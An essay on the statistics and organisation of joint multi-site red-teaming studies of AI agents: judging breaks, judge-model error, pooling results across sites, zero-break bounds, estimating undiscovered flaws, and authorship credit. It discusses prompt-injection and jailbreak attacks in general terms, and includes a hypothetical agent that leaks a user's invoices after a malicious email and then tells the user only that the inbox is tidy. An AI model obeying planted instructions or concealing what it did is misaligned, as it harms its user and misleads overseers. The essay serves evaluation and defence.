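Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) made the method popular with *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. They asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones, and gave every team the same data on 146,028 pairings of a player and a referee. They compared the answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the darkest-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

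The range exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. The two highest estimates were very uncertain, and without them the maximum is 1.71. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Still, a journal that published one team's result at random would have had a 31% chance of reporting no significant effect.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made risky choices. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. Many teams had similar brain maps before applying their own cutoffs for what counted as active. However, when the organizers applied a common cutoff and a common definition of each region to everyone's maps, the answers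 still varied about as much.

In a third study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They reached 89 conclusions, because some teams answered separately for two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 called it untestable with the data. The organizers recorded 107 features of the teams and their analyses, but these left about 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. Teams also drew different conclusions from similar numerical results.

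Organizers may have picked unusually contentious questions for these studies. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts recheck one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts agreed with the original for 34 of the 100 claims. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, five analysts would all have agreed with the original on only about 22% of claims, so the disagreement was concentrated in certain claims. Observational studies were less robust than experiments.

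More expertise is not an obvious solution to disagreement between teams. Differences in expertise explained little of the disagreement in the red-card, immigration and 100-claim studies. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* provides some contrary evidence from fNIRS, a method that measures brain activity with light.

### Did the teams answer the same question?

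Critics think vague questions caused much of the disagreement. In *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025) explain that some analysts in the red-card study apparently compared how often the two groups got red cards, while others tried to isolate racial bias. Someone studying bias might adjust for a player's position, since defenders may commit more fouls, but that adjustment would be a mistake in a simple comparison.

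The red-card results fit this explanation. The three teams that adjusted for nothing beyond the number of games reported odds ratios of 1.38 to 1.71. The six teams that adjusted for at least six other variables reported 1.12 to 1.34. The ranges don't overlap, though the groups are small and the teams also used different statistical models.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) makes a similar objection to the immigration study. The study used several measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, in areas as different as pensions and housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they copied a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a good defense of the study as a picture of ordinary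 research, but it doesn't show that teams would disagree as much about a precise question.

Vagueness is unlikely to explain all the disagreement. The brain-imaging questions named a region and a feature of the task, and Aczel and colleagues excluded claims too ambiguous to match to a single statistical test. They consider vagueness a plausible cause of the remaining disagreement but could not test this.

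A precise question specifies what medical researchers call an estimand, the exact quantity a study is trying to estimate. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, Kowall and colleagues (2025) suggest that some of their analysts answered different questions because they had different estimands. In clinical trials, an estimand has five parts, which translate fairly directly to red-teaming.

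| Part of the estimand | What a joint red-teaming study has to define |
|---|---|
| Population | The agents and scenarios the result is about |
| Treatment | The kind of attack and the attacker's budget |
| Outcome | The forbidden action and what counts as evidence of it |
| Events that interrupt the test | How to count runs that crash, hit a limit or stop to ask the user a question |
| Summary measure | Breaks per attempt, or the share of scenarios with at least one break |

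### What counts as a break?

Suppose a scenario forbids an agent from leaking its user's invoices, and a malicious email asks the agent to forward them to an outsider. The agent does something different in each of four runs:

- It sends the invoices, but the mail server rejects the message.
- It writes the message and asks the user whether to send it.
- It sends the outsider the names of the files but not the files.
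- It sends all the invoices and tells the user only that the inbox is tidy.

Three sites can all read the logs correctly and still report different numbers of breaks. A site that counts only leaked invoices will report one, a site that also counts failed attempts to send them will report two, and a site that counts any step toward the attacker's goal will report four. In the government institutes' joint test, human annotators and judge models disagreed in a similar way over agents that paused partway through a harmful task.

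Recording each stage separately is better than arguing over the right threshold. The log can show whether the agent began to comply, whether it tried to complete the forbidden action, and whether it succeeded. Readers can then apply their own threshold. Whoever judges the fourth run also needs the action log, because the agent's reply to the user contains no sign of the leak.

Intent is harder to judge than actions. An agent that emails invoices to the wrong Maria may have obeyed a planted instruction or confused two contacts, and its written reasoning doesn't always show which. A study can avoid this question by also running the same tasks without the attack and comparing the results to see how much the attack contributed. Judges then only have to decide what the agent did in each run. If the agent leaks invoices in 6% of runs with the malicious email and 5% without it, the attack probably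 made little difference.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two judges read the same 200 transcripts. One reports breaks in 20 of them and the other in 18, with 12 in common. The judges disagree on only 14 transcripts, so their raw agreement is 93%. This figure is high mostly because neither judge reported a break in 174 of the transcripts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

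κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected if each judge reported breaks at random, at the same rate as before. Both would report a break 10% × 9% = 0.9% of the time, and neither would 90% × 91% = 81.9% of the time, so *C* is 82.8%. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

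The overlap is also worth reporting, since both judges called a break in only 12 of the 26 transcripts where either did. Overlap was even lower in the brain-imaging study. Teams typically agreed on 93% to 99% of the points in the brain, depending on the question, but mostly because they agreed on which points were inactive. Among points that any team called active, the typical overlap was between 0 and 0.06, where 1 is complete overlap.

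But kappa also depends on how common breaks are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real breaks (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of other transcripts (its specificity). Its kappa against the truth is 0.87 if half of the transcripts contain breaks and 0.36 if 1% do. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so a high kappa from a sample full of breaks is a poor guide to how the judge will do on an agent that rarely fails.

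Two raters' scores can correlate highly even when the raters use different thresholds. In the red-card study, two people who did not know the research question rated players' skin tone from photographs. Their ratings correlated at 0.92, but one put 626 players in the lightest category and the other put only 451. Two sites could likewise rank transcripts from harmless to harmful in nearly the same order and still report very different numbers of breaks.

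### How reliable are judge models?

Several recent studies found high agreement between judge models and people. *SynChain* (2026), which tested attacks on agents that operate computers, had people check 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They saw the task, the log, the final response and any files the agent had made, and agreed with the judge on 96 runs (kappa 0.91). The judge's four errors were all false alarms. A statistical test found no evidence of systematic bias, but four errors were too few for it to detect any, even though all four went the same way.

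Some comparisons include too few cases to be very informative. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared a judge model with human experts on 25 test cases for each of two agents and got kappas of 0.72 and 0.82. A single changed verdict could account for the difference between the two kappas.

People are an imperfect standard too. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of planted instructions, people agreed more with a judge model (kappa 0.91) than with each other (0.78) about whether an attack succeeded. Two judge models agreed with each other even more (0.94), but this could partly be because they make the same mistakes. Agreement about how useful the agent's work was was lower, with all kappas between 0.5 and 0.6.

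Choosing a different judge can change the results. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared four judge models with the consensus of two human raters and found kappas from 0.74 to 0.94. The main judge's five errors were all false alarms, while the strictest judge missed ten successful attacks. The raters agreed with each other only 89% of the time on whether a model had complied. If the consensus left out the responses the raters disagreed about, the judges weren't tested on the hardest cases.

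Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of judge changed which model looked more vulnerable. When success was judged by a set of fixed rules, an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic assessment of judge models. It compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, under realistic attacks, they did only slightly better than chance on average. Developers usually validate judges on a fixed set of examples, but attacks can produce outputs that the judges handle badly. Some attacks score well mainly because they trigger false alarms.

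The contrast with *SynChain* may be partly due to the task, since deciding whether a text is harmful takes more judgment than checking a log to see whether an agent sent a file. But attackers who can see a judge's verdicts will keep whatever the judge accepts, including attacks it accepts by mistake. A joint study should therefore validate its judge on a sample of the attacks it collects, separately for each language and type of scenario.

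### Correcting low rates for judge error

False alarms matter most when breaks are rare, because there are so many harmless attempts that could trigger them. If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, an observed rate of 8% implies a true rate of about 5.7%, and an observed rate of 3.5% implies about 0.6%. An agent that looked a little over twice as secure as another would really be about ten times as secure.

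In the second case, 10,000 attempts would contain about 57 real breaks. The judge would catch about 52 of them and raise nearly 300 false alarms, so about six in seven reported breaks would be mistakes.

*SynChain* shows how an impressive judge could run into this problem. The judge's kappa and four false alarms imply that either 32 or 64 of the 100 runs were real breaks, so it wrongly flagged about 6% or 11% of the runs that were not. Even at the 6% false-alarm rate, the judge would report a break rate of about 7% for an agent whose true rate was 1%.

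Small errors in the judge's specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If the specificity were 98% instead of 97%, an observed rate of 3.5% would imply a true rate of 1.7%, about three times the earlier estimate. At 96%, the formula gives a negative rate. Estimating a specificity of around 97% to within one point requires about 1,100 human-checked transcripts without breaks, but some of these checks used only about 100 transcripts.

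Having people check every reported break takes less work. In the example, they would read about 350 of the 10,000 transcripts and remove nearly all the false alarms. Finding the few breaks that the judge missed is harder. A random sample of 500 unreported attempts would probably contain none of them, and finding none would not rule out that 0.6% of unreported attempts are breaks, which is as high as the estimated break rate.

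### Ways to settle a verdict

Programs that check an agent's actions solve much of this problem, because they can check every attempt for whether a message was sent or a file changed. They should be the first choice wherever the forbidden outcome leaves a trace. But a program that looks for an exact file name will miss an agent that retypes the file's contents into an email. Crude rules can also fail completely on text. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that searched for set phrases and scored one attack at 0% on every model, while another judge scored the same attack at up to 43%, even on GPT models.

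Yes-or-no criteria written in advance help with whatever a program can't check, but all sites have to share them. Silberzahn and colleagues argue that preregistration would not have prevented the variation in their study, because each team could have registered a different but defensible analysis. If twenty sites each preregister their own definition of a break, none can change its definition after seeing the results, but the study still has twenty definitions. Before the real attempts begin, every site should judge the same 50 or so practice transcripts, including some chosen because they are hard to judge, and the coordinators should rewrite any criterion that the sites apply differently.

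Blind double rating shows how often two people applying the same criteria agree. Both judge the same transcript without knowing each other's verdict, which model was attacked, or which site made the attempt. This roughly doubles the rating work, so a large study might reserve it for reported breaks and a random sample of the rest. The raters should come from different sites, since colleagues may share unwritten assumptions.

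An adjudicator then has to settle the disagreements, and their rulings can change the reported rate a lot. In the kappa example, the rate is 6% if only the 12 shared breaks count and 13% if all 26 do. The adjudicator should therefore come from a site that neither made the attack nor rated it, read the full log, and give a written reason based on the criteria. If the criteria don't settle a case, the adjudicator should mark it as unclear, and the study should report its rate with and without such cases. A ruling that changes how raters read a criterion should also apply to transcripts they have already judged, so that the definition of a break doesn't drift during the study.

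Appeals can catch mistakes that everyone else missed, but they are likely to favor whoever can file them. The spring 2025 contest let contestants appeal to human experts, and contestants have good reason to challenge a rejected break but none to challenge one that was wrongly accepted. If only attackers can appeal, the attack success rate will tend to rise, even if every ruling is correct. The target developer should be able to challenge accepted breaks under the same deadline and standard of evidence. The adjudicators should also recheck a random sample of verdicts that nobody appealed, because attackers and developers will both overlook some errors in their own favor.

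## How can results from many sites be combined?

Once the sites have settled their verdicts, the simplest way to combine their counts is to add up all the breaks and divide by all the attempts. This often makes the result look far more certain than it is, because sites differ and attempts by the same person resemble each other. Better methods exist, but none can remove a mistake that every site shares.

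### Three sites and two margins of error

Suppose three sites attack the same agent, with 500 attempts each, and find 10, 25 and 40 breaks. Their break rates are 2%, 5% and 8%. Adding everything up gives 75 breaks in 1,500 attempts, or 5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,500),

or about 1.1 percentage points.

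Chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap between 2% and 8%, though, so the sites must differ. An analyst can allow for this by treating each site as a single observation. The three rates have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 3 points, so the standard error is 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. Because three observations are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, the analyst uses Student's t-distribution and multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of 1.96. The margin grows to about 7.5 points.

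Both margins are correct. The narrow one applies to the average these three sites would find if they kept going with the same attackers and set-ups, while the wide one applies to the average across all the sites that might have taken part. A fourth site's result is even harder to predict and, on the same assumptions, could be as high as 20%.

The wide interval runs from −2.5% to 12.5%, but a break rate can't be negative. Calculating on the log-odds scale, which rules out negative rates, gives roughly 0.7% to 22%. The calculation also assumes that the three sites are a random sample of possible sites. Institutes that volunteer for a joint study are probably more skilled than average, and no formula corrects for that.

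If the organizers have the resources for more work, they should usually add sites. Quadrupling the attempts at the same three sites would reduce the expected margin only from 7.5 points to about 7.2. Spreading the original 1,500 attempts across ten sites that vary as much as these three would reduce it to about 2.4.

### Fixed-effect and random-effects averages

Researchers who combine published studies usually take a weighted average, choosing the weights in one of two standard ways. In a fixed-effect average, they assume that every site is measuring the same true rate and weight each site by 1/*s*², where *s* is the standard error of its result. In a random-effects average, they assume that the true rates differ and weight each site by 1/(*s*² + τ²), where τ² is the between-site variance (the variance of the sites' true rates).

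In the example, the variance of the three observed rates is 9 (in squared percentage points). Sampling error accounts for about 0.9 of that, so τ² is about 8.1. The true rates therefore typically differ from their average by τ, or about 2.8 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple total | 5.0% | ±1.1 points | The average rate at these three sites |
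| Fixed-effect average | 3.7% | ±0.9 points | A single rate that all sites share |
| Random-effects average | 4.9% | ±7.5 points | The average rate across sites like these |

The fixed-effect estimate is lower because a low break rate has a smaller standard error, so the site that found the fewest breaks gets the most weight. This is a problem in a security test, where finding few breaks may just mean that the attackers were weak.

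The random-effects margin also depends on the method. An older method, still the default in some software, would use a multiplier of 1.96 and give a margin of only 3.4 points. *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) recommends the t-based alternative. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* gives the same advice and warns that the older method tends to underestimate between-study variance with fewer than about ten studies.

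The t-based method can give intervals that are too narrow when sites differ greatly in size. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) found this in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* by simulating sets of 2 to 11 studies. They recommend a more cautious version that never lets the correction shrink the standard error. When they applied the methods to three real studies of a gene variant and childhood arthritis, the cautious interval included the possibility of no association and the other two intervals excluded it, so someone choosing a method after seeing the results could have chosen the conclusion. Their simulations didn't cover very rare events, so a study that expects only a few breaks per site should model the counts directly.

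### When a simple total reverses the answer

Adding up counts can also rank two agents in the wrong order. This can happen when one site has strong attackers, another has weak ones, and each divides its effort unevenly between the two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 20 breaks in 100 attempts (20%) | 162 breaks in 900 attempts (18%) |
| Weak attackers | 18 breaks in 900 attempts (2%) | 1 break in 100 attempts (1%) |
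| Total | 38 in 1,000 (3.8%) | 163 in 1,000 (16.3%) |

Agent B had the lower break rate at both sites, but its overall break rate is more than four times the other agent's because the strong attackers spent most of their time on it. Comparing the agents within each site and then averaging the differences avoids this distortion. Giving every agent the same share of each site's attempts would prevent it.

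### Partial pooling

Organizers may want a good estimate for each site as well as a single overall rate. Hierarchical models estimate the sites' rates and the spread between them together, and pull each site's estimate toward the overall average. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes these models as a compromise between using each site's result alone, which ignores what the other sites learned, and assigning the overall rate to every site, which ignores real differences. The government institutes used this approach, called partial pooling, on their cybersecurity results.

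Sites with less data are pulled more strongly toward the average. A site's estimate keeps a share τ²/(τ² + *s*²) of its distance from the average. In the example, the site with an 8% break rate made 500 attempts, so its estimate moves only to about 7.5%. Suppose a fourth site made just 50 attempts and found nothing. With the average and τ² unchanged, and its sampling error calculated from the overall rate of 5%, its estimate would be about 2.7%, which is more believable than 0% given what the other sites found.

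Taking each site's results at face value (τ infinite) and pooling them completely (τ zero) are the two extremes of the same model. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) compares them on eight studies of coaching for the SAT, an American college-entrance exam. Keeping the studies separate fitted the observed results best, but complete pooling looked better after a standard penalty for estimating eight numbers instead of one. A close fit to the sites' past results is therefore weak evidence that the sites really differ.

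Partial pooling can mislead if one site differs for a known reason. If only one team has found an attack that works, a hierarchical model will lower the estimate of that team's success rate, as if the high rate were partly luck. Organizers can add the type of attack to the model, and should also publish the unadjusted counts.

### What I-squared measures

Reports of pooled results usually include a figure called I-squared, which is roughly the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance:

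*I*² = τ² / (τ² + *s*²),

where *s*² is now a typical site's sampling variance. For the three sites it is 8.1/9, or about 90%.

*Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) explains that I-squared compares the differences between studies with the sampling error, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the sites differ enormously, though people often read it that way. I-squared rises as studies get larger, even if the true differences stay the same. If each of the three sites had made only 100 attempts, I-squared would be about 63%, and with 5,000 attempts it would be about 99%, but τ would still be 2.8 points in both cases. A joint study should therefore report τ, which is in the same units as the break rate.

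I-squared also varies with the formula used to calculate it. Higgins and López-López applied different formulas to the same 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and got values from 47% to 94%. Much of that range came from formulas they advise against, but it is still a reason to give small differences in I-squared little weight.

Some researchers conclude that they shouldn't pool results when sites disagree this much. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* points out that describing the results in words instead doesn't remove the disagreement and may be more subjective. For three sites with rates of 2%, 5% and 8%, it is probably best to report all three rates and then try to find out why they differ.

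### Fifty attempts by one person

Attempts by one person resemble each other because a skilled attacker succeeds more often than a novice, and most people reuse their favorite ideas. Fifty attempts by one person therefore reveal less about an agent than one attempt each by fifty people.

Statisticians measure the resemblance with a within-person correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts by the same person are no more alike than attempts by different people, and 1 if each person always gets the same result. When everyone makes *m* attempts, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is

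total attempts / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With 20 attackers making 50 attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 1,000 attempts are worth about 170 independent ones. The margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide as the simple formula suggests. No matter how many more attempts the same 20 people made, the total would never be worth more than 200 independent ones. If 100 people made ten attempts each, the 1,000 attempts would be worth about 530 independent ones.

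Dziemian and colleagues report a break rate of 4.82% for agents using tools directly, with a margin of error of 0.14 percentage points. That margin implies about 90,000 attempts, assuming they are independent. If the 50 most active contestants made 88% of these, as they did in the contest overall, they averaged about 1,600 each. Even a correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would then make the interval about four times as wide. Dziemian and colleagues suggest judging each attack several times in future, which would show how much the model's randomness matters but wouldn't make one person's attacks less similar.

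The easiest fix is to calculate a rate for each attacker and treat attackers as the observations, just as the t-based margin treats sites. A hierarchical model that groups attackers within sites can use the data more efficiently. Both methods need an anonymous code identifying who made each attempt, so nobody can apply them later if a site submits only its totals.

### What zero breaks proves

If an agent's true break rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no breaks in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 attempts, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a site that finds no breaks in 300 attempts can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, giving 0.1% for 3,000 attempts.

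Clustering weakens this bound. If six people made 50 attempts each, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts by the same person, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 51 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 6%. Even a real rate of 1% is high for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text, since 100 independent attacks would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

A test that finds no failures can still miss many, as an experiment on an older chatbot shows. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2-7B, without any special attack, and looked at one response to each. None succeeded. They then collected 100 responses to each request, with the wording unchanged. A judge model found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by one of the researchers put the figure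 at about 42%. If every response had about a 0.5% chance of success, roughly 42% of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 tries, but 50 single tries would still all fail about three times in four.

The bound is weaker still against an attacker who adapts. The formula assumes that future attacks will resemble the 300 that failed, but a determined attacker studies those failures and tries something else. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%. Similarly, replayed contest attacks failed against OpenAI's newer model, but new attacks from GPT-Red sometimes worked. A report of zero breaks should therefore include who the attackers were, how long they had and whether they could learn from each try. For adaptive attackers, it is better to count whole campaigns than single attempts. If ten skilled teams each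 spend a week on an agent and all fail, the same formula only shows that the success rate for such teams is below about 26%.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Break rates don't show how many distinct flaws remain. Ecologists face a similar problem when estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects their inspections missed.

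Suppose two red teams examine the same agent separately. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it found 30% of all flaws, its 15 imply a total of

20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

The teams have found 29 different flaws between them out of an estimated total of 50, so about 21 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough, because the total would be 60 if the teams had 5 flaws in common and 43 if they had 7.

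The estimate is too low when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Suppose the agent has 105 flaws, 10 of them easy to find. Each team finds 7 of the easy flaws, and about 5 of these overlap. The first team also finds 13 of the 95 hard flaws and the second finds 8, with about 1 in common. The teams again have 20 and 15 flaws with 6 in common, so the formula gives 50, less than half the true number.

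Teams that share tips or read the same lists of known attacks will find more of the same flaws, which also lowers the estimate, while teams that specialize in different areas will find fewer of the same flaws and raise it. If one team tests only in Japanese and the other only in English, they could have no flaws in common, and the formula would give no answer. The developer also has to leave the agent unchanged between the two rounds, and someone has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. An organizer who counts every wording as a separate flaw will find little overlap and greatly overestimate the total.

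Because the easy flaws in AI agents are often public knowledge, the estimate is best read as a minimum. It is still useful for deciding when to stop testing. If two teams find 20 flaws each and 19 are the same, a third team with the same skills probably won't add much, though one with different skills might.

When many attackers test a system, organizers can use the number of flaws found only once to estimate how likely the next break is to expose a new one. Suppose a study collects 400 breaks, and 12 of them each exploit a flaw that appears in no other break. The Good-Turing method estimates that the next break has a 12 in 400 chance, or 3%, of exposing a new flaw. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a refined version to language models, using the number of items that appeared once, twice and so on to predict how many new ones further queries would reveal. *An Upper Bound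 on the Probability* (2026) addresses the related question of how likely a software user is to run into an undiscovered defect. For red-teaming, these predictions hold only if the next attackers search in the same way as the last ones, so they are least reliable for a criminal looking for a flaw that no tester has tried.

### Can success rates from different studies be compared?

Combining published attack success rates would save organizers work, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these rates often can't be meaningfully compared, let alone averaged. Their 2024 workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, concluded that such rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Their later paper is slightly less strict and sets out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful.

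The first is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody would judge a new drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who didn't. The comparison between one attack's best of 392 tries and another's only try was the same kind of mistake.

Extra tries can account for most of an attack's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues sent ordinary harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each, with its responses set to be very random, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also used about 50 tries, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The sophisticated attacks may therefore have added little beyond repeated asking, although the two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't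 strictly comparable.

The second condition is that the measurements are valid. Judge errors can make them invalid, and so can badly chosen test items. In one published set of "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they judged only one a clear violation. A model that answered the other nine would have looked unsafe.

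Several papers from 2026 try to make success rates more comparable. They disagree about what to do with effort:

- He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give every attack the same number of calls to the target model. With 5 calls on one small model, an attack guided by a language model beat random variations of the request by 60.5% to 43.5%. With 100 calls, the random variations won by 96.0% to 91.5%.
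- *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps the budget that each attack's inventors used, so as to reproduce the attack faithfully, and shows its cost next to its success rate.
- *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to successes that took more steps. A success counts for between 0.8 and 1, and a failure for 0.

The approach of He and colleagues seems the best of the three for a joint study, especially since they plot success at every budget up to the limit, so a reader can look up the result at the budget of the attacker they worry about. But attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can take different amounts of effort. One of their attacks needed very few calls to the target because another model did a lot of work first, so He and colleagues count the attacker's own calls separately. The discounted score is harder to defend, because an attack that uses up its whole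 budget still gets at least 80% of the credit, and a different discount could change the ranking.

None of these proposals standardizes how sites judge whether an attack succeeded. When Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small models, translating requests into less common languages ranked first by one measure and last by another. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a judge model counted only convincing, specific answers. On one model, 31 of 50 responses had just translated the request back into English.

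They also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the budget and how the first attack searched. The first attack's success rate fell from 64% to 16%, while the second's rose from 32% to 66%. Because they changed both the budget and the search method for the first attack, the result doesn't show how much the budget mattered. They also didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance.

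Averaging published rates is therefore unlikely to be useful. A joint study can do much better by fixing the budget, scenarios and judge in advance. It should also pool the records of individual attempts instead of each site's final rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many comparisons can't be repaired afterward without these records. An analyst can use them to recalculate every site's rate for one try or ten, and to apply a new judge to all the transcripts.

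### Errors that every site shares

Adding sites reduces errors that differ from site to site, because high and low errors partly cancel out. An error that affects every site in the same way stays in the average. Suppose an agent's true break rate is 2% and every site uses a judge that catches 90% of breaks but wrongly flags 3% of harmless attempts. The sites will report about 4.7% on average. With 300 sites making 500 independent attempts each, the margin of error would be only 0.1 points, so the interval would exclude the true rate. I-squared would be close to zero, and a reader might take the sites' agreement as a sign that the result was right.

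*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from judge models' raw scores, and describes this practice as the status quo in AI evaluation. The usual margin of error covers only chance variation between attempts, so the calculation has to account for the judge's mistakes separately.

Shared code causes the same problem. If a simulated inbox never delivers certain messages, attacks that depend on them will fail at every site. In the joint agent test that UK AISI took part in, Singapore ran all the main fraud and leakage tests on one platform, with the same two judge models for every language. This made the languages easier to compare, but a fault in the platform could have affected all of them. The human annotators could also see the judges' verdicts while they worked. Seeing the verdicts may sometimes have swayed the annotators,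 so the judges' true error rates could be higher than reported.

The model that guides an attack can also share errors with the model that grades it, so the attack can succeed by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using separate models for the two jobs, but disclose that their own study used the same model for both in two of its eight attacks.

To detect errors that all the sites share, a study has to check the shared software and judge against something independent. Two or three sites could run the common scenarios on software they built themselves. Coordinators could also slip transcripts with known verdicts into every site's queue, including clean ones that look suspicious, and measure how often the judge gets them wrong. The easiest check is to run a second judge from a different developer on the transcripts already collected and have people read the ones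 where the two judges disagree. This requires no new attacks, but it will miss any mistake that both judges make.

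## Who gets credit for a shared finding?

Rebuilding shared software, rerunning other people's attacks and rereading disputed transcripts make a joint study more reliable but do little for the careers of the people who do this work. Universities mostly reward the first and last names on a paper, while companies that pay for reports of security flaws mostly reward whoever reports a flaw first. A joint red-teaming study recruits people from both systems, so its organizers need to decide early how to reward the work that neither system does much to reward.

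### The middle of a long author list

Authors get credit for a paper and take responsibility for it. This works well when three authors did everything together. Coles, DeBruine and colleagues (2023), in *‘Big team’ science challenges us to reconsider authorship*, cite the standard that medical journal editors recommend. Every author should contribute substantially to the writing and to some other part of the work, approve the final manuscript, and be accountable for all of it. But someone who collected data in one of 44 countries can hardly vouch for the data from the other 43. The order of the names also can't show that one person wrote the software and another recruited the participants.

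Many papers now include a statement of who did what, but hiring committees may not read it. Steven Cooke, an ecologist who has sat on many selection panels, says in *ECR Asks* (Wilson, 2025) that "we're not downloading the paper to read the credit statement", except perhaps for a large paper in a top journal. *Team science criteria and processes for promotion and tenure* cites an analysis of 92 universities whose promotion criteria emphasized things like author order more than contributions to a team.

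This hurts people in supporting roles the most. *Task specialization across research careers* found that junior scientists in these roles were middle authors on almost 75% of their papers, compared with about half for junior scientists who specialize.

Promotion committees may be more open to change than their decisions suggest. Potter, Mansur and colleagues (2024), in *Is team science valued in the academic promotions process?*, interviewed 24 people who oversee promotions at the University of California, San Francisco. Many said that leading grants and being first or last author still mattered most, and several thought this put early-career team researchers at a disadvantage. Yet in a follow-up survey, 14 of 19 respondents rated a formal evaluation of a researcher's essential contributions as important or very important, compared with 7 for first or senior authorship.

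One explanation is that committees value teamwork but can't measure it. Potter and colleagues found no department with metrics for it. The coordinators of a joint study could help by writing letters that describe what each person built, tested or checked. The letters would take little effort, though a survey of 19 people at one university is weak evidence that they would work.

### Contributor roles and written agreements

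The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), introduced in 2014, lists 14 roles, such as software, project administration and writing, and authors say which ones they filled. In its *Authorship Contribution Guidelines*, Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programs, similarly expects papers to have a contribution section, because a middle author may have created all the infrastructure for a project and otherwise have no way to show it on a CV.

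Large teams usually rely on people to report their own roles. Coles and colleagues warn that free-riders may exaggerate what they did, and that visiting researchers may leave out their local partners, especially in poorer countries. Red-teamers have an advantage because software can log who made each attempt. But CRediT is too coarse to use by itself, since its "investigation" role would cover both someone who made 5,000 attempts and someone who made ten.

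The Psychological Science Accelerator puts its rules for authorship in writing. Its *PSA 002 and 003 Collaboration Agreement*, which covered two studies, required authors to get local ethics approval, fill at least one role besides writing, read the full manuscript closely, give any feedback they had and approve its submission. Laboratories that collected data had to document every stage on a tracking sheet, and their heads vouched for their staff's work.

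The agreement then sorted authors into four tiers:

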